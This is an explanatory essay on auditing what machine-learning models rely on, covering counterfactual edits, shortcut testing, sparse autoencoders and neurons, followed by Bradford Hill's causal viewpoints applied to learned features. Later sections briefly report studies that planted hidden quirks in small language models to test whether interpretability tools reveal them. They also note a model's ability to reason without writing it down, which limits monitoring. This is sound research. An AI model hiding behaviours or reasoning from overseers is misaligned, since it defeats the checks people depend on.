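The COVID-19 auditors made counterfactual edits when they swapped the left and right markers between X-rays. To make such an edit, the auditor copies an input x and changes only one feature to get x′, then runs the model on both and records the difference in output, f(x′) − f(x). The average difference over many inputs measures how much the model relies on that feature. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals.

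A model may respond a little to any disturbance, so an audit also needs a baseline for comparison. *ISAAC* (Tarantino, Kim and colleagues, 2026) audited models that predict whether a drug will bind to a protein. It altered some of the parts of the protein that existing knowledge suggests should matter, then altered the same number of parts elsewhere in the protein in the same way. If m is the median change in output for the relevant parts and k the median change for the others, the model's score is |m| / (|m| + |k|). A model whose output moves by 0.6 for relevant parts and 0.2 for the rest scores 0.75, and a score of 0.5 means the two medians are equal in size. Models that predicted about equally well differed substantially in this score. One weakness is that the changes keep their signs when the median is taken, so a model whose output rises sharply for some relevant parts and falls sharply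 for others may score as low as one that barely responds to them.

An edit can only test a feature that someone has thought of. It can also introduce new features, such as a faint outline around a pasted letter, and the model may respond to those. Some features cannot be edited separately from the rest of the image. A patient's age affects the bones, the heart and the blood vessels, so there is no single part of the X-ray to swap.

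### Shortcut testing

Brown and colleagues developed shortcut testing for attributes like age. They change how strongly the network encodes age, rather than changing the age shown in the image.

1. They train a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for age, that share the same inner layers.
2. They scale the training signal from the age output. A positive scale makes the inner layers encode age more strongly, a negative one makes them encode it less, and zero gives an ordinary disease classifier.
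3. They repeat this for 25 scales, five times each, which yields 125 networks.
4. For each network, they measure how well a probe can predict age, and how much the rate of correct and false alarms varies with the patient's age.
5. They compute the rank correlation between the two measurements.

If the networks that encode age more strongly also perform more unevenly across ages, the encoding is at least part of the cause.

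To see whether the method works, the team varied the data. In the original X-rays, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. The researchers removed some images to create a biased dataset with a gap of 11.2 years and a balanced one with no such difference. The correlation was −0.22 for the original data, −0.67 for the biased data, and not significantly different from zero for the balanced data. (It is negative because a larger probe error means weaker encoding.)

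The same experiment shows why a probe cannot establish whether a model relies on a feature. Brown and colleagues compared networks from which a probe could predict age equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance varied by 1.6% per decade of patient age in networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% in those trained on biased data. In a skin-disease model, age was strongly encoded and performance was very uneven, but the two were not significantly correlated. Acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the model often missed acne in older people. The researchers think the uneven performance has another cause, but a p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence that age plays no part.

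Shortcut testing needs a named attribute, a label for it on every patient, and enough computing power to train 125 networks. It also addresses a narrower question than a reviewer would ask. Because age affects disease, Brown and colleagues count its influence as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. The result describes the networks that a training procedure tends to produce, so it may not apply to a network a hospital has already bought.

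### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use edits and shortcut testing only if they already suspect a particular shortcut. To find shortcuts that nobody suspects, they try to divide a network's internal activity into parts that people can inspect one at a time. The individual units, or neurons, long seemed unsuitable because many respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the *superposition hypothesis*, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, which is a particular combination of neurons.

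A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to find these directions by rewriting the larger network's activity as a few active features. Let x be the list of activations in one layer.

- Encoding: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc). Each number z_j is the strength of feature j. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most features are inactive for any given input. There are many more features than neurons, often 32 times as many.
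- Decoding: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Column j of the matrix W_dec is the direction of feature j, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant.
- Training: minimize the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them.

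A person or a language model then reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and names the feature. This doesn't establish whether the network relies on it, so researchers *ablate* the feature, or switch it off. They set z_j to zero, reconstruct the activity, add back the part x − x̂ that the autoencoder didn't capture, and run the rest of the network. If m is some measure of the output, such as the log-probability of an answer, the effect of the ablation is m with z_j = 0 minus m without the change. Doing this separately for tens of thousands of features is slow. Researchers can estimate the effects more quickly by multiplying −z_j by the gradient of m with respect to z_j, because they can compute the gradients for all features at once.

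### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these tools in an experiment similar to the proposed review. They built a classifier on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a test set drawn from the same data could not have shown whether the classifier had learned profession or gender.

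The researchers estimated the effect of ablating each autoencoder feature and found 67 that mattered to the classifier's answers. They inspected each one and judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. They switched off those 55 and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

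| Classifier | Matches profession (%) | Matches gender (%) | Accuracy for worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons switched off | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

On the balanced biographies, a classifier that ignored gender would match the person's gender half the time. After the ablation and retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data from the start, though the researchers had used no biographies of male nurses or female professors to repair it. They could make no sense of the neurons by inspection, so for the neuron row they used labelled balanced data to choose which 55 to switch off. The result was much worse, even with this advantage.

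The conditions were favourable. The classifier had only two professions to distinguish, and the people judging the features had designed the dataset and knew that gender was the shortcut. The result doesn't show how well experts would do without that knowledge. The judges also decided only whether a feature was relevant to the task, which is easier than describing a causal path.

The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variance in the model's activity unexplained, so any shortcut in that remainder would be missing from the list of features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders specialized for rare concepts. Profession accuracy rose by a further 1.7%, and the new features accounted for some of what the general autoencoder had missed.

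### Do autoencoders find real features?

An autoencoder's output is hard to check in language models because nobody knows the true list of features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore made artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. They trained four kinds of autoencoder on it, each with room for 3,200 features. All four explained 71% of the variance, which would normally pass as a good reconstruction, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most frequent features, so they would tend to miss a shortcut that affects few patients.

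The team then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones, whose directions had to stay close to random starting values. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90 on a test of whether another language model could describe the features well enough to predict when they would be active. On a test of editing one fact about a city while leaving others alone, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72. Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

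The comparison is less damning than it looks, because "close to random" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. Such a direction can still have a component of up to 0.6 along any direction perpendicular to the starting one, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the score for editing facts dropped to about 0.6, and the explained variance dropped to 0.58, against 0.85 for an ordinary autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

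If switching off a direction changes the output, the network relied on something along that direction, whether or not an autoencoder chose it well. The random baselines cast doubt on a separate claim, that the direction corresponds to the concept in its label. A causal justification needs both claims to be true, because a reviewer judges the feature by its label.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts problems with the labels by their source. Some come from the autoencoder, which may split one concept between two features with no sensible boundary, or produce a feature that seems to track a concept but has arbitrary exceptions, which another feature covers. A feature labelled "hospital name" might fail to activate for one hospital, so an auditor who switched it off would leave part of the shortcut in place. In other cases the feature is sound, but the language model that describes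 it misses what its examples have in common, such as a word ending or a topic. Another language model usually grades the description, so the error can go unnoticed.

Guo and colleagues found a more basic problem in how researchers choose features to examine. Researchers often rank features by how closely their activity correlates with a behaviour, then assume that the top ones cause it. In one example, the Gemma-2-9B model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people commonly speak in Turkey. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, but switching off the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403.

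Across four pairs of language models and autoencoders, the gradient estimate correctly predicted whether an ablation would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases where the ablation had any effect. Predictions from a probe were right in only 17% to 35% of those cases. This is partly because the probe used only the final position in the prompt, so it often wrongly predicted no change when the feature was active earlier. But many practical methods have the same limitation, and the gradient avoids it with only one backward pass per prompt. The gradient estimate becomes unreliable for very large changes, so developers should confirm important cases by running the intervention itself.

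Another way to test these tools is to plant a behaviour in a model and see whether the tools reveal it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, built 61 small language models, each with one of three quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods to instil the quirks, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then applied four interpretability techniques, one of which uses a second language model to describe the first model's activity in words.

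How easily the techniques revealed a quirk depended heavily on how the model had acquired it. Most earlier tests had added the quirk through brief extra training at the end. When the researchers mixed it into the model's normal training data, it was often harder to find, and when one model acquired it by imitating another, it was usually much harder. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. Models learn real shortcuts from their ordinary training data, so tests that add the quirk at the end probably overstate how often a developer would find one. However, these models had only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

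### Returning to single neurons

In the autumn of 2026, several researchers argued that autoencoders had been largely unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata re-examined a well-known neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers, including Cammarata, had taken it as evidence that networks arbitrarily combine unrelated concepts. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of them are easy to interpret.

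Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis, but other teams have found supporting evidence in language models. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explaining a model's behaviour takes about as few neurons as autoencoder features. Marks and colleagues needed some 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia-70M's performance on a grammar task, while fewer than 100 features explained most of it. The two results seem to conflict partly because the teams defined neurons differently. Arora and colleagues counted the hidden units of the model's feed-forward layers, whereas Marks and colleagues counted every coordinate of the model's internal activity.

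*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines both what activates each neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates for both a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. It adds the name "John" in both cases, though someone who looked only at the inputs would think it had two unrelated functions. An automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name, so a reviewer given that description would be judging the wrong feature.

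Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So if a developer ablates one neuron related to a patient's hospital and the diagnosis stays the same, the model may still rely on the hospital, because other neurons may have supplied the same information.

Readable parts help a reviewer only if there are few enough to read. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. Their sparsity figures come from one model. They kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the parts of each layer that were active for a given word, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the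 same increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

Others doubt that the essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Hilton's estimate does not refute Cammarata, because most of a model could be understandable even if researchers have not yet understood most of it. But the estimate matters more to a developer who has to submit a list of features this year.

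### What developers can recover today

In tabular models, such as those that predict a patient's risk from a set of records, the features are named before training begins, and a developer can change any column and observe the result. Changing each of 50 columns once for 10,000 patients takes half a million predictions, which most such models can make quickly. When columns overlap, though, changing only one can produce an impossible record, such as a 30-year-old patient with 40 years of employment. Changing one column at a time also misses effects that depend on a combination of columns, and 50 columns already form 1,225 pairs. The developer can still usually establish which columns matter, but the causal justification has to address what a column stands in for, as with the browser that may have been a proxy for conscientiousness.

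With image classifiers, developers can test the shortcuts they suspect. In medicine, earlier failures have supplied a fairly long list of these. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists scanner models, rulers, chest drains and the origin of a pathology slide, among others. A developer can edit a ruler out of an image, and can use shortcut testing for age, or for the hospital if the records name it. No dependable method exists yet for finding patterns that nobody has thought of, like whatever in a knee X-ray predicts beer drinking. Cammarata's results on image networks are encouraging, but an interpretable neuron in a network that recognizes everyday objects is easier to name than a slight difference in contrast between two X-ray machines. Removing a shortcut is also harder than finding it. *SHORTKIT-ML* cites evidence that traces of an attribute may persist in a network's internal activity after a developer has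 tried to subtract that attribute.

Recovering the features a large language model relies on works best for one narrow decision at a time. A developer who builds a classifier on a language model can trace the features behind its answers, as Marks and colleagues did, though on a much larger model the list will be longer and less complete. Researchers can also investigate a particular behaviour after the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an auditor used neurons to help find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

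Nobody can yet list everything a general-purpose model relies on. Anthropic's interpretability team long worked towards such a full account by decomposing models into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team has shifted to work that can help with safety sooner, such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of specific misbehaviour. Developers can't get a full account by reading the model's written reasoning either. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

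## Hill's nine viewpoints applied to a learned feature

Once developers know which features a model relies on, a reviewer has to judge whether each one has a sound causal connection to the outcome. Epidemiologists face a similar task when people exposed to some dust or diet fall ill more often than others. Their best-known guidance is a list of nine "viewpoints" in *The Environment and Disease* (1965), by the British medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill. The reviewer can adapt each viewpoint into a test of a learned feature, but must first separate two causal questions that are easy to confuse.

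### Causing the output and causing the outcome

Whether a feature changes the model's output is a question about the model. Whether the feature is causally tied to the outcome is a question about the world. The effect in the model is the difference f(x′) − f(x) that an edit produces. The corresponding effect in the world is

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)),

where Y = 1 means that the outcome occurs, and do(X = 1) means that somebody makes the feature present instead of merely finding it present. In the earlier example, pasting a watermark onto a cloudy image would raise the model's estimate of risk from 24% to 80%, an effect of 56 percentage points. The effect on the patient's health would be zero.

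*Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (2024) warns that an effect in the model does not generally indicate causation in real life. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how business researchers confuse the two. They find that a model's predictions rise with some feature, then write that the outcome itself rises with it, usually without acknowledging the change.

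A common example is the statement that a lender's model would have approved an applicant if their income had been higher. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) points out that such a statement is correct by definition about the loan decision, because the model makes that decision. It may still be wrong about what would make the applicant more likely to repay. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) lists this among four types of problem with explanations, describing it as one where the explanation correctly identifies what drives the model but wrongly implies that the same thing drives events. A reviewer could easily make this mistake when a developer submits a careful intervention study, because the evidence is rigorous and causal but concerns only the model.

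A causal justification has to show both that a feature affects the model's output and that it is causally connected to the outcome in the world. The developer lists the features that meet the first condition, and those that also meet the second pass. Reviewers may find the second condition harder to judge outside medicine. Causal research typically starts from a theory of its subject, and *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025) notes that it isn't obvious what such a theory would look like for a model that predicts loan default.

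### The viewpoints as tests

Hill was addressing occupational physicians, who wanted to know which working conditions made people ill. He assumed an association too clear to attribute to chance, and asked what the physicians should consider before deciding that causation was the most likely explanation. He declined to discuss the philosophical meaning of causation. For preventive medicine, he said, the decisive question is whether changing the exposure would change how often the illness occurs. His nine viewpoints are strength, consistency, specificity, temporality, biological gradient, plausibility, coherence, experiment and analogy.

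Hill's oldest example of *strength* is the chimney sweep. Even in the early twentieth century, sweeps died of scrotal cancer at some 200 times the rate of workers without special exposure to tar or mineral oils. He also noted that cigarette smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers. He argued that any other cause of such an excess would have to be so closely linked with smoking that people should be able to detect it.

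A little algebra shows why. Suppose that smoking is harmless, and that a hidden factor multiplies the risk of cancer by R. If a fraction p₁ of smokers and a smaller fraction p₀ of non-smokers have this factor, the ratio of their risks is

(1 + p₁(R − 1)) / (1 + p₀(R − 1)),

which can never exceed p₁/p₀, however large R is. To explain a ninefold risk, the hidden factor must be at least nine times as common among smokers. With the watermark, the hidden factor is the hospital. Every image with the mark comes from the first hospital and no image without it does, so p₁ is 1, p₀ is 0, and the limit disappears. In the earlier example, disease was eight times as common among marked images, which is nearly as strong as the link between smoking and lung cancer. Strength therefore offers little protection against shortcuts, because a shortcut can be perfectly tied to the source of the data.

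For *consistency*, Hill cited the advisers to the US Surgeon General, who found the association between smoking and lung cancer in 29 retrospective and 7 prospective studies. He gave more weight to agreement between different methods than to exact repetition, which may only repeat a mistake. Suppose researchers compare ulcer surgery patients with hernia surgery patients by asking both groups about recent domestic crises. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he can put off hernia surgery. Crises will then seem to cause ulcers, however often researchers repeat the study.

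Retraining a network on the same images is an exact repetition of this kind. If ten retrained networks all rely on the watermark, that shows only that the watermark is easy to learn. Testing the link at other hospitals is more informative, but DeGrave, Janizek and Lee warn in an early version of *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) that good results on outside data are not enough to ensure that a model relies on medically relevant signs. For example, two hospitals may both X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, and a model that recognizes the machine would do well at both.

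Hill's example of *specificity* is a nickel refinery in South Wales. Over ten years, 16 of its workers and pensioners died of lung cancer, where national rates predicted about one, and 11 died of nasal cancer, where they predicted a fraction of one. Deaths from other causes were close to normal, and all the excess deaths were among men employed in the chemical processes. But Hill warned against relying too much on specificity, because one cause can have many effects. Milk, for example, once spread scarlet fever, diphtheria, tuberculosis and typhoid.

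A reviewer can apply the same idea by checking whether a feature predicts something it should have no connection with, as when the Dartmouth team's networks predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays. Epidemiologists call such an outcome a negative control. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, give the example of alcohol and tuberculosis, where overcrowding may increase both. Head lice can serve as the negative control, because overcrowding helps them spread and alcohol doesn't cause them. If drinkers still have more lice after researchers adjust for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably failed, and the link between alcohol and tuberculosis is in doubt too. Good negative controls are hard to find, because most things that overcrowding affects are connected with tuberculosis in other ways.

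*Temporality* concerns "which is the cart and which the horse". A diet may lead to a disease, or the early stages of the disease may change what people eat. For a predictive model, this means checking for leakage, which is information that enters the data only after the outcome has occurred or been recognized. The chest drain that revealed a collapsed lung was a leak. *FADO* reports another in data from a real marketing experiment, where a standard SHAP analysis highlighted a leaked outcome. A very high attribution score is therefore a reason to check when the feature's value was recorded.

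A *biological gradient* means that more exposure brings more disease. Each year, lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smoking doctors, 0.57 of those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 of those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 of those who smoked more. A reviewer might similarly check whether patients with more extensive opacity are more likely to have pneumonia. But Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, point out that a confounder can produce a gradient too. For example, Down's syndrome becomes more common with each successive birth because the mother is older. The reviewer's check is also limited to a gradient among patients. In shortcut testing, Brown and colleagues instead vary how strongly networks encode age and look for a gradient in the networks' behaviour, which answers the question about the model.

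The same distinction matters most for *experiment*. Hill thought the strongest support for causation may come from seeing an illness become rarer after a factory reduces its dust or people stop smoking. The closest equivalent for a learned feature is to edit it or cover it up. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes how networks trained on wrist X-rays focused on the printed labels, while those trained with the labels covered focused on anatomy such as the bones. This is good evidence about what the networks used, but not about what goes wrong in wrists.

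Real-world experiments can also mislead. Rothman and Greenland imagine a test of the old theory that swamp gas causes malaria. Draining the swamps lowers the malaria rate, as the theory predicts, but only because it also removes the mosquitoes. Likewise, a developer who drops the first hospital's images to remove the watermark also removes that hospital's patients, scanner and high disease rate from the data.

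*Coherence* means that a causal interpretation should not seriously conflict with what doctors know about the disease. A causal link between smoking and lung cancer, for example, fit the rise of both over the same generation. *Analogy* allowed Hill to accept weaker evidence that a drug or virus was harmful in pregnancy, because doctors already knew the effects of thalidomide and rubella. Shimonovich and colleagues find little clear use for either viewpoint, and Rothman and Greenland remark that inventive scientists can find analogies everywhere. For learned features, analogy may be more useful as a reason for suspicion. An unfamiliar mark in the corner of an X-ray deserves a closer look because a metal token has misled a model before.

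### Why Hill would not demand plausibility

Hill thought it would help if a suspected cause was biologically plausible, but he was "convinced we cannot demand" this, because what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. When Percival Pott connected scrotal cancer with chimney sweeping in the eighteenth century, no biological knowledge supported the connection. In the nineteenth century, an essayist on the fallacies of statistics thought it would be ridiculous for a passenger who caught typhus on an emigrant ship to blame the vermin on the bodies of the sick, though we now know that body lice spread typhus. Rothman and Greenland attribute the remark to a writer named Cheever, in 1861, who held that an adequate cause had to be "reasonable in itself".

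Suppose a shipping line in 1861 had a model that predicted typhus from lice, and a reviewer who approved only plausible features. The reviewer would have removed lice, the real cause, and might well have kept bad air, which a leading theory of the time blamed for disease.

Hill rejected hard-and-fast rules of evidence. None of his viewpoints could settle whether a relationship was causal, and he did not require any of them. He meant them to help people decide whether some other explanation was at least as likely as cause and effect. Kundi (2006), in *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence*, treats temporality as the one essential viewpoint, which is reasonable because a cause must come before its effect. Hill did not make this exception himself, although *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* reports that he did. A rule that every feature must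 have a plausible causal story would be stricter than anything Hill asked for.

### The watermark and the opacity compared

The COVID-19 example contains one feature that reviewers should reject and one that they should keep, although both are effects of the disease.

| Viewpoint | Question | Watermark | Lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is disease much more common when the feature is present? | Yes | Yes |
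| Consistency | Does the link hold at new hospitals? | No | Yes |
| Specificity | Does the feature predict only what it should? | No, it predicts anything that differs between the hospitals | Mostly; it accompanies several lung diseases |
| Temporality | Does the feature come before the disease? | No | No |
| Gradient | Does more of the feature go with more disease? | No, it is either present or absent | Yes |
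| Plausibility | Can a specialist name a causal path? | Yes, through admissions | Yes, through inflammation |
| Coherence | Does the link fit other known facts? | Yes | Yes |
| Experiment | Does changing the feature change the disease? | No | No |
| Analogy | What does the feature resemble? | Known shortcuts | Signs that radiologists use |

Five of the nine tests give the same answer for both features. Plausibility is one of them, because the watermark does have a causal link to infection. Infected patients tend to go to the first hospital, and that hospital marks its images. A reviewer who asked only for a believable causal path would have to approve the watermark.

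Consistency separates the two features most clearly, and it is the test closest to Bellamy and colleagues' definition of a shortcut. Specificity also helps, because the watermark would predict patients' home addresses about as readily as their infections. The watermark's lack of a gradient is weaker evidence, since many useful signs are also either present or absent.

Even the consistency test can mislead a reviewer who compares the wrong numbers. In the earlier example, the risk of disease for a patient with opacity differed greatly between the two hospitals, but only because the disease was more common at the first. At both hospitals, opacity was six times as common in diseased patients as in healthy ones. When a feature is an effect of the disease, the reviewer should compare how often it appears in people with and without the disease, rather than how often people with the feature have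 the disease.

Opacity also does badly on temporality and experiment, two tests that Hill's readers tend to value highly, because it appears after the infection and removing it would not remove the infection. Changing opacity would not change how often the disease occurs, so it does no better than the watermark on Hill's decisive question. Hill made his list for people deciding what to remove from a workplace, so this result isn't a fault in the list. A radiologist looks for effects of a disease, so many of the best features in a diagnostic model will be anticausal.

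The obvious fix is to swap the roles and test whether the disease causes the feature. Opacity then satisfies temporality, because the disease comes first, and treating the patient serves as the experiment. As pneumonia clears, the opacity normally fades, while the next scan at the same hospital still has its watermark. But the swap doesn't always separate the two features. Preventing the infection might have removed the watermark too, because a healthy patient might have gone to a different hospital or to none. The reviewer therefore needs to know which way the claimed causal path runs before choosing the tests, and still has to ask whether that path exists in the new setting.

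### From checklist to rival explanations

Rothman and Greenland accept that a cause must precede its effect, but find exceptions to, or serious difficulties with, the other eight viewpoints. Strong associations can be non-causal, and weak ones, such as the one between passive smoking and lung cancer, can be causal. A cause may also act inconsistently. Blood transfusions, for example, can transmit HIV only if the virus is in the blood. They speak favourably of using the viewpoints to derive predictions that differ between rival explanations.

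Their example is the finding that women who took oestrogen had more cancer of the womb lining. One explanation was that oestrogen causes the cancer. The rival was that it causes bleeding, which sends women to a doctor who then finds cancers that were already there. If the rival were right, the excess should have been greatest among women who had taken oestrogen only briefly, since the bleeding starts early. Long-term users had the same excess, so early detection could explain only a small fraction of the cases. (The result also sits awkwardly with the prediction that risk would rise with longer use, which Rothman and Greenland don't discuss.)

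This approach suits learned features well because the reviewer can test rival explanations without knowing any biology. Suppose a network relies on a faint haze that no radiologist recognizes, and either the disease or the first hospital's scanner produces it. If the scanner does, healthy patients at the first hospital should have the haze too. If the disease does, diseased patients at other hospitals should have it. However, the reviewer can only test explanations that somebody has thought of.

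Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, go further and regard the list as "an early rough cut" that epidemiology should have left behind. They knew of no study that had tested whether causal conclusions based on such criteria are more likely to be correct. A reviewer who used the nine tests would therefore have no established error rate for them.

Phillips and Goodman want to revive the neglected end of Hill's address, where he discusses when to act. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, and replace a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace on fair evidence. But he would want very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they dislike or give up smoking. Phillips and Goodman criticize the first example for ignoring what pregnant women might want, but they endorse the principle that the evidence required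 should depend on how bad each mistake would be.

The evidence needed to remove a feature could likewise depend on the consequences of removing it. Covering the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray has almost no downside, so a slight suspicion is enough to justify it. Removing age from a risk model may lead to missed diagnoses, so a reviewer should want stronger evidence that using age does harm. A rule requiring the same proof for every feature does not account for this difference.

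Kundi also warns against treating a lack of evidence for causation as evidence against it. One analysis that Kundi quotes applied Hill's criteria to diesel exhaust and multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and claimed to have confirmed that there was no causal relationship. The criteria can confirm this only if the exposure began after the disease. Likewise, a reviewer who rejects a feature for lack of causal evidence has enforced a burden of proof and has not shown that the feature is a shortcut. There may be good reasons to place that burden on developers, but the record should state whether the feature was rejected for lack of evidence or because it was found to be a shortcut.

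Shimonovich and colleagues keep most of Hill's list and restate it using newer tools, chiefly causal diagrams and GRADE, a widely used system for rating the certainty of medical evidence. They draw a plausible story as arrows in a diagram, so that other people can dispute each arrow separately. They restate consistency as transportability, meaning whether an effect found in one population carries over to another. In their invented data, overcrowding alone multiplies the risk of tuberculosis by 3.5 in one population but by 2 in another, possibly because unmeasured factors interact with it differently. Reviewers using GRADE do not raise their confidence when studies agree, since the studies may all share a bias, but they lower it when studies disagree and nobody can explain why.

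These repairs make the viewpoints more precise, but applying them still requires the same background knowledge. An epidemiologist can draw an arrow from alcohol to a weakened immune system because other researchers have studied that step. Any arrow a reviewer drew for the unnamed haze would be a guess. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, written for its own assessments, still presents Hill's viewpoints alongside the newer frameworks.

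### Correlation and mechanism

Some philosophers think Hill was too lenient about mechanisms. According to the Russo–Williamson thesis, which Federica Russo and Jon Williamson put forward in 2007, a causal claim in medicine needs two kinds of support. In Williamson's later version (*Establishing causal claims in medicine*, 2019), one normally has to establish both that the cause and effect are appropriately correlated and that some underlying mechanism accounts for the correlation. A correlation alone may come from chance, bias or a common cause, and evidence of a mechanism helps to exclude these.

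If the thesis is right, it supports the demand for causal justifications. Training consists largely of finding correlations, so developers already have those but lack the mechanism.

*Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) calls the discovery of mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method". Its main evidence comes from two nineteenth-century physicians. John Snow traced cholera to the water supply by going from door to door. Ignaz Semmelweis found that medical students' dirty hands caused childbed fever in one ward of a Vienna hospital, and that disinfecting them reduced deaths. Many doctors rejected both findings for lack of a plausible mechanism, and people died unnecessarily. Snow's and Semmelweis's conclusions were sound even though the mechanisms they proposed were wrong or doubtful. Russo and Williamson draw the opposite lesson from Semmelweis, because his claim won acceptance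 only once germ theory had supplied a mechanism. The missing mechanism explains why doctors held out, but it doesn't show that they were right to do so.

The chapter adds the everyday example of people in Turkey, who knew for centuries that water turns the spirit raki cloudy without knowing why. It also distinguishes between showing how one thing could cause another and showing how it actually does. Only the actual mechanism proves the causal claim, and a developer's plausible story usually describes just a possible one. Outside medicine, *The Russo-Williamson Theses in the social sciences* (2012) finds that the requirement for both kinds of evidence does not hold in research on the causes of unemployment.

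Defenders can weaken the thesis, as the philosopher Donald Gillies does by asking only for a mechanism that general background knowledge makes plausible. This fits the history of smoking, where the statistics were convincing before anyone had confirmed how smoke causes cancer. But unless the standard for plausibility is high, people can nearly always think of a plausible mechanism, at least in the social sciences. Illari, in *Mechanistic evidence*, argues that the original thesis is ambiguous, partly about how much evidence of a mechanism it requires. It also matters whether "mechanistic evidence" means evidence about a mechanism or evidence of a particular type. A clinical trial can provide evidence that some mechanism exists without revealing what it is.

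These objections concern whether a causal link exists, and they weaken the demand for causal justifications less than they might seem to. The 2011 chapter itself accepts that generalizing to new populations is typically safer when the mechanism is known. Knowing how paracetamol relieves pain, for example, helps doctors identify when it will work. Semmelweis could do without knowing the mechanism because he wanted to save patients in the hospital where he had gathered his evidence, but a developer who sells a model to other hospitals needs a reason to expect the link to hold there too.

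## How well plausible stories separate true from false associations

For many features, a developer can offer only a plausible story. How much a reviewer learns from it depends on how often developers can also find plausible stories for spurious features.

Let π be the share of candidate features that are real, in the sense that they have a causal link to the outcome that holds where people will use the model. Let a be the chance that reviewers find a story for a real feature, and b the chance that they find one for a spurious feature. By Bayes' rule,

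P(real | story) = πa / (πa + (1 − π)b).

Take some invented rates. Suppose 10% of candidate features are real, and reviewers find a story for 90% of the real ones and 60% of the spurious ones. Out of 1,000 features:

| | Real | Spurious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
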